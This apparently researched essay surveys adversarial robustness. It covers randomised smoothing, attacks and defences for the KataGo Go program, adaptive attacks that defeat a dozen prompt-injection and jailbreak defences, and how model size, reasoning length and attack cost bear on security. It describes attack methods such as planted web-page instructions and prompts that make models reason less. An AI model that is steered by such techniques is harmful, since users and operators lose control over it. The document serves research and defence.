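Randomised smoothing offers a proof in place of a search. The developer makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, runs an ordinary classifier on all of them and takes the most common label. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that no change to the picture shorter than $R$ can alter the resulting label, where

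$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the picture's individual numbers. $p_A$ is the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, and $p_B$ is the probability of the runner-up. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations, so 0.9 becomes 1.28 and 0.1 becomes $-1.28$. With $\sigma = 0.5$,

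$$R = 0.25 \times (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64$$

The proof assumes the least favourable classifier that would give these probabilities. In the case of two labels, a change of length $d$ can reduce the winning label's probability to

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - d/\sigma\big)$$

but no lower. At $d = 0.3$ that is still about 75%. At $d = 0.64$ it is 50%, and the label is about to lose its majority. Nothing in the argument depends on how the attacker finds the change, so the guarantee holds even against someone who knows every weight in the network.

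For a neural network, the developer has to estimate the probabilities from samples. If 1,000 noisy copies all receive the same label, she can be 99.9% confident that $p_A$ is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of about 1.23. To certify each camera picture this way, a robot would have to run its network 1,000 times per picture. The noise also makes the classifier less accurate. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers within a radius of 0.5 for 49% of pictures, using a classifier that was right on 67% of unaltered ones. For a radius of 3, the figures were 12% and 44%.

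These radii are small. A change of length 1 could turn one pixel from black to white, or shift 1,000 pixels by 8 brightness levels out of 255. A change of length 0.64, spread evenly over a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, shifts each colour value by less than half a level. A mannequin that fills 100 by 100 pixels and alters each of their colour values by 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, makes a change of length about 52, some 80 times the 0.64 radius.

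Cohen and colleagues also proved that $R$ is the largest radius that can be guaranteed from the two probabilities alone. For any change longer than $R$, some classifier with those probabilities would switch its label. The robot's own classifier might keep its label, but the certificate doesn't guarantee it.

The certificates for familiar pictures therefore don't cover a wholly new situation. A picture of that situation can have its own certificate, but this guarantees only that the label will stay the same for pictures close to it, not that the label is correct. If the software mistakes the mannequin for a person, smoothing may certify "person" for all pictures close to the one of the mannequin.

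### Three attempts to defend a Go program

The main test of these ideas on a whole agent comes from Go. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried to protect KataGo from the ring attack, in which a weak opponent captures a large circular group of stones. They expected Go to be a favourable case because KataGo is far better than any human, an opponent can make only legal moves, and beginners can learn to stop the attack after a few minutes of explanation.

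KataGo's developer, David Wu, had already begun one defence in December 2022, starting 0.08% of the program's practice games from hand-written ring positions. He later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The retrained program never lost to the original attacker. Tseng and colleagues then trained new attackers against it.

For their own defence, they alternated between training the defender and training the attacker for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its practice games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker, and then the attacker trained against the improved KataGo. They also built a new Go program with a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. Some people had blamed the ring weakness on KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board step by step.

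| Defence | New attack | Defender's search (visits per move) | Attacker's wins | Attacker's training compute, as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, to December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| | Ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| | Ring | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| Ring and gift positions, to May 2024 | Larger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, from the last round | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
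| | Ring, from the last round | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| | Ring, from a separate attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The shares include the training of any earlier attacker that the new one started from, which explains the odd figure for the transformer. Training the transformer took only 563 GPU-days, while training the original ring attacker had taken 2,223, and adapting that attacker to the transformer took about 409 more. The result is good evidence that the weakness doesn't come from convolutional networks alone, but only weak evidence of how much compute an attack on a fully trained transformer would take.

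Most of the new attacks were variations on the old one. One attacker built bigger, oblong rings, another kept the group inside the ring very small, and a third left many of its own stones open to capture. The attacker facing the transformer crowded the board. A person would find these differences unimportant and could save the ring in each case by capturing the group inside it. The defended programs had evidently learned to handle particular rings without learning how to handle rings in general.

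In the gift attack, which was new, KataGo gives away two stones, apparently predicting that it can capture one in return. The rules forbid the recapture because it would repeat an earlier position, and the attacker uses the pause to revive a group that had seemed dead. KataGo had trained under this rule, and one of its inputs even marks the moves that the rule forbids.

The defences helped somewhat. Before them, the original attacker won 97% of games at 4,096 visits. The separate attacker in the table won 81% of games against the nine-round defender at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, and more training did not help it. However, the nine-round defender became worse at ordinary Go, and lost 66% of its games to the undefended version it had started from.

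Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness, because a program that plays only copies of itself is unlikely to explore strange positions, but they did not test this directly. They also cite another team's program, which combines both types of network and resists known ring positions better, though not completely.

One obstacle was the computation needed to find attacks. Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training the defender. Attackers that were more varied and took less computation to train would let a developer find more weaknesses, and later work on language models has pursued this. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes training an attacking model and several defending models together. An attacker trained against an unchanging defender learned tricks that worked mainly on that defender, whereas training against several different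 defenders pushed it to look for the particular weakness of each.

### When the attacker has read the defence

Tseng and colleagues would have reported a complete success if they had tested Wu's defence only against the original attacker. Developers of defences for language models have similarly often tested them only against a published list of old attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 such defences, some meant to stop prompt injection and others to stop jailbreaks, using methods adapted to each one.

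| Type of defence | Defences | Success of adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions that keep the model to its task or rules | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | over 95% each |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | 100% each |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| A separate model that flags suspicious text | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | over 90% each |
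| | PIGuard | 71% |
| A hidden check that the attacker isn't supposed to know | Data Sentinel | all cases |
| | MELON | 95% |

Most of these defences had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. MetaSecAlign, for example, let through 2% of the fixed attacks in a standard benchmark. The researchers also tested MELON against an attacker who knew nothing about the defence, and the attack still succeeded 76% of the time, so keeping the method secret gave only modest protection.

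More than 500 people took part in a parallel contest. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, and the contestants as a group succeeded in all of them. The comparison favours the contestants because a single success by any of them counted for the group.

A fixed list of attacks overstates robustness partly because developers build the defence after the list exists. They may have trained on those attacks or similar ones, and they publish the version that stops them. Suppose there are 1,000 ways of phrasing an attack and the list contains 20. A defence that blocks all 20, and 90% of the rest, has an attack success rate of zero on the list. An attacker who picks other phrasings at random needs about ten attempts on average to succeed, and one who learns from failed attempts may need fewer.

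Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they thought most likely to beat each defence, allowed it plenty of computation, and in some tests let the attacker see the detector's confidence score, so the percentages in the table don't estimate what happens in ordinary use. They also used different benchmarks for different defences, so the percentages can't be used to rank them. They consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers. None of the 12 defences confines untrusted text with software outside the model, which is CaMeL's approach, so the results aren't evidence against it.

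Other teams have since found smaller gaps between fixed and adaptive attacks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that, against a set of defences including PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign on one small model, the success rate rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adapted ones. The highest adaptive success rate for the strongest defences was 50%, well below what Nasr and colleagues achieved. The studies differ in their models, benchmarks and attackers' effort, and the term "adaptive" doesn't specify how much effort the attackers made.

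In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an automated attacker made more than 20,000 attempts to extract secrets from nine defended configurations. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The defence that held was ordinary program code that checked each answer before the user saw it, and no secrets got through in 15,000 attacks. Such a check suits secrets that a developer can specify beforehand, but it would be harder to write one that recognises a bad business decision.

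A failed adaptive attack can also make a model look more robust than it is. *RAISED* (2026) presents a training method that makes models resistant to fixed attacks, and also tests it against an attack that learns from the model's responses. That attack got no useful feedback and never improved. The paper does not count this as evidence of robustness, because a better attack might have made progress, and it limits its claims to fixed attacks.

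### Do larger models resist better?

Mądry and colleagues found that a network needs considerably more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify ordinary pictures. Howe and colleagues tested a family of language models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, before any adversarial training, and found that larger models were not consistently more robust. On film reviews, their attack almost always fooled the smallest model and fooled the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million, and on a task that involved comparing word lengths, size made no difference.

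Model size helped more when the researchers added adversarial training. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of resistance, and they were better at resisting hostile text placed slightly differently than in training. But each round took so much more computation that they used more in total.

Studies of unusual but non-hostile text suggest that added size helps less as models grow. In *FLUKE* (2025), misspellings in school mathematics problems caused trouble at a rate of 10% for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and 2% for models with 70 billion and 405 billion. Adding negation caused more trouble, at rates of 22%, 17% and 18%. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) split ordinary text into unusual tokens. A 4-billion-parameter model lost 21% of its score on mathematics problems, and a 14-billion-parameter model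 lost 16%. Most of the overall improvement came between 4 and 8 billion parameters. Nobody chose these edits to defeat a particular model, so the results are better evidence of how models handle clumsy users than of how they handle attackers.

### Does more reasoning help?

A developer can also let a model reason for longer before it answers. Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI tried this with two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, without training them against the attacks. In many settings, the attacker's success rate fell towards zero as the reasoning grew longer. For example, when the researchers planted instructions in a web page that the model had to read, enough reasoning stopped the attack in most cases.

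They also asked forty people to attack o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without telling them which level they faced. A successful attack took an average of 11.0 attempts at the lowest level, 15.6 to 16.8 at the three middle levels, and 22.6 at the highest. The attackers still found the 20 working prompts that the researchers wanted at every level.

Reasoning helped most when the rules were clear. When the model had to refuse harmful requests under a policy with grey areas, an automated attacker soon found wordings that the policy arguably allowed, and more reasoning made little difference. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to the policy and the grading rather than to a failure of the model, but an attacker may still get the information he wants.

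An attacker can also interfere with a model's reasoning. Some prompts made the models, especially o1-mini, think less than usual, which made them easier to fool. But attacks also succeeded more often in the 5% of cases where a model thought longest than in typical cases, at every level except the lowest. The long reasoning may have caused these failures, or the hardest attacks may have led to both long reasoning and failure. Kumar, Roh and colleagues showed in 2025 that an attacker can provoke long reasoning on purpose by planting decoy puzzles, though their aim was to raise the cost of running the model.

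*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found similar benefits in smaller, openly available models. But if the attacker could read the intermediate reasoning, longer reasoning consistently made the models less robust. A plausible reason is that longer reasoning has more places where harmful or secret content can appear, even if the final answer leaves it out. An agent that acts on its intermediate steps may have the same problem.

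More reasoning also seems to work best on models that are already hard to attack. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra reasoning added more protection after a model had trained on attacked data, and suggested that this is because the attack then resembles things the model has seen before. If that explanation is right, longer reasoning makes adversarial training more valuable but can't replace it, and it will help least in the most unfamiliar situations.

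### Is it enough to make attacks expensive?

None of these methods has made a capable agent impossible to attack, but several have made attacks take more effort. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most robust model was Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker could query it 150 times and 66% when the attacker could use the full budget. A developer might call the model fairly safe based on the 87% if the effort an attack takes matters, or insecure based on the 66% if it only matters whether a successful attack exists.

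People who think cost is enough can point out that attackers have budgets. Let $F$ be the cost of finding an attack, $M$ the number of victims it works on, $V$ the gain from each, and $c$ the cost of staging it each time. The attack pays if

$$M(V - c) > F$$

If $F$ is \$10,000, $V$ is \$60 and $c$ is \$10, the attacker needs more than 200 victims for the attack to be worthwhile. Doubling $F$ raises that number to 400, while someone who wants to stop a single robot would give up at a much lower $F$. The developer can also keep $M$ small by repairing the weakness quickly. Tseng and colleagues found that they needed few resources to defend against any one known attack, and an attacker who has to search again after each repair pays $F$ again.

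The same formula can also support the opposing view. When thousands of companies use one model, $M$ may be large enough to justify almost any search, and the attacker may finish searching on his own copy before anyone notices. $F$ also falls as computers get cheaper and models do more of the searching. Nasr and colleagues ignored the cost of their attacks because they wanted to measure the strength of each defence, not the limits of the attacker. They accept that security can rest on computation, as it does in cryptography, where breaking a code would take more computing than anyone can manage. A defence is not secure in that sense if an attacker can break it with a day's computing on a cluster of ordinary graphics processors.

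Howe and colleagues tried to measure whether the attacker or the defender gains as both use more computation. For each model they studied, doubling the computation used for adversarial training forced the attacker to use more, but less than twice as much, to keep a 2% success rate. If the attacker's computation grew with the square root of the developer's, for instance, the developer would have to quadruple the computation used for training to double the attacker's. Larger models shifted the balance towards the defender. Extrapolating from models of up to about 12 billion parameters, the researchers think defence could eventually require less computation than attack if that trend continues. The attacker also had to find a new string for each text, while the developer trained the model only once, so these growth rates don't show which side uses more computation in total.

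The cost of an attack is a reasonable standard of security for the delivery robot, since a late parcel is worth little to an attacker and the company can retrain the fleet within days. It is a poor standard for the dispatcher if one email can extract gate codes from every company that uses the same model. It is also inadequate where a single success would do irreversible harm, because an attacker may be willing to lose money to cause that harm.
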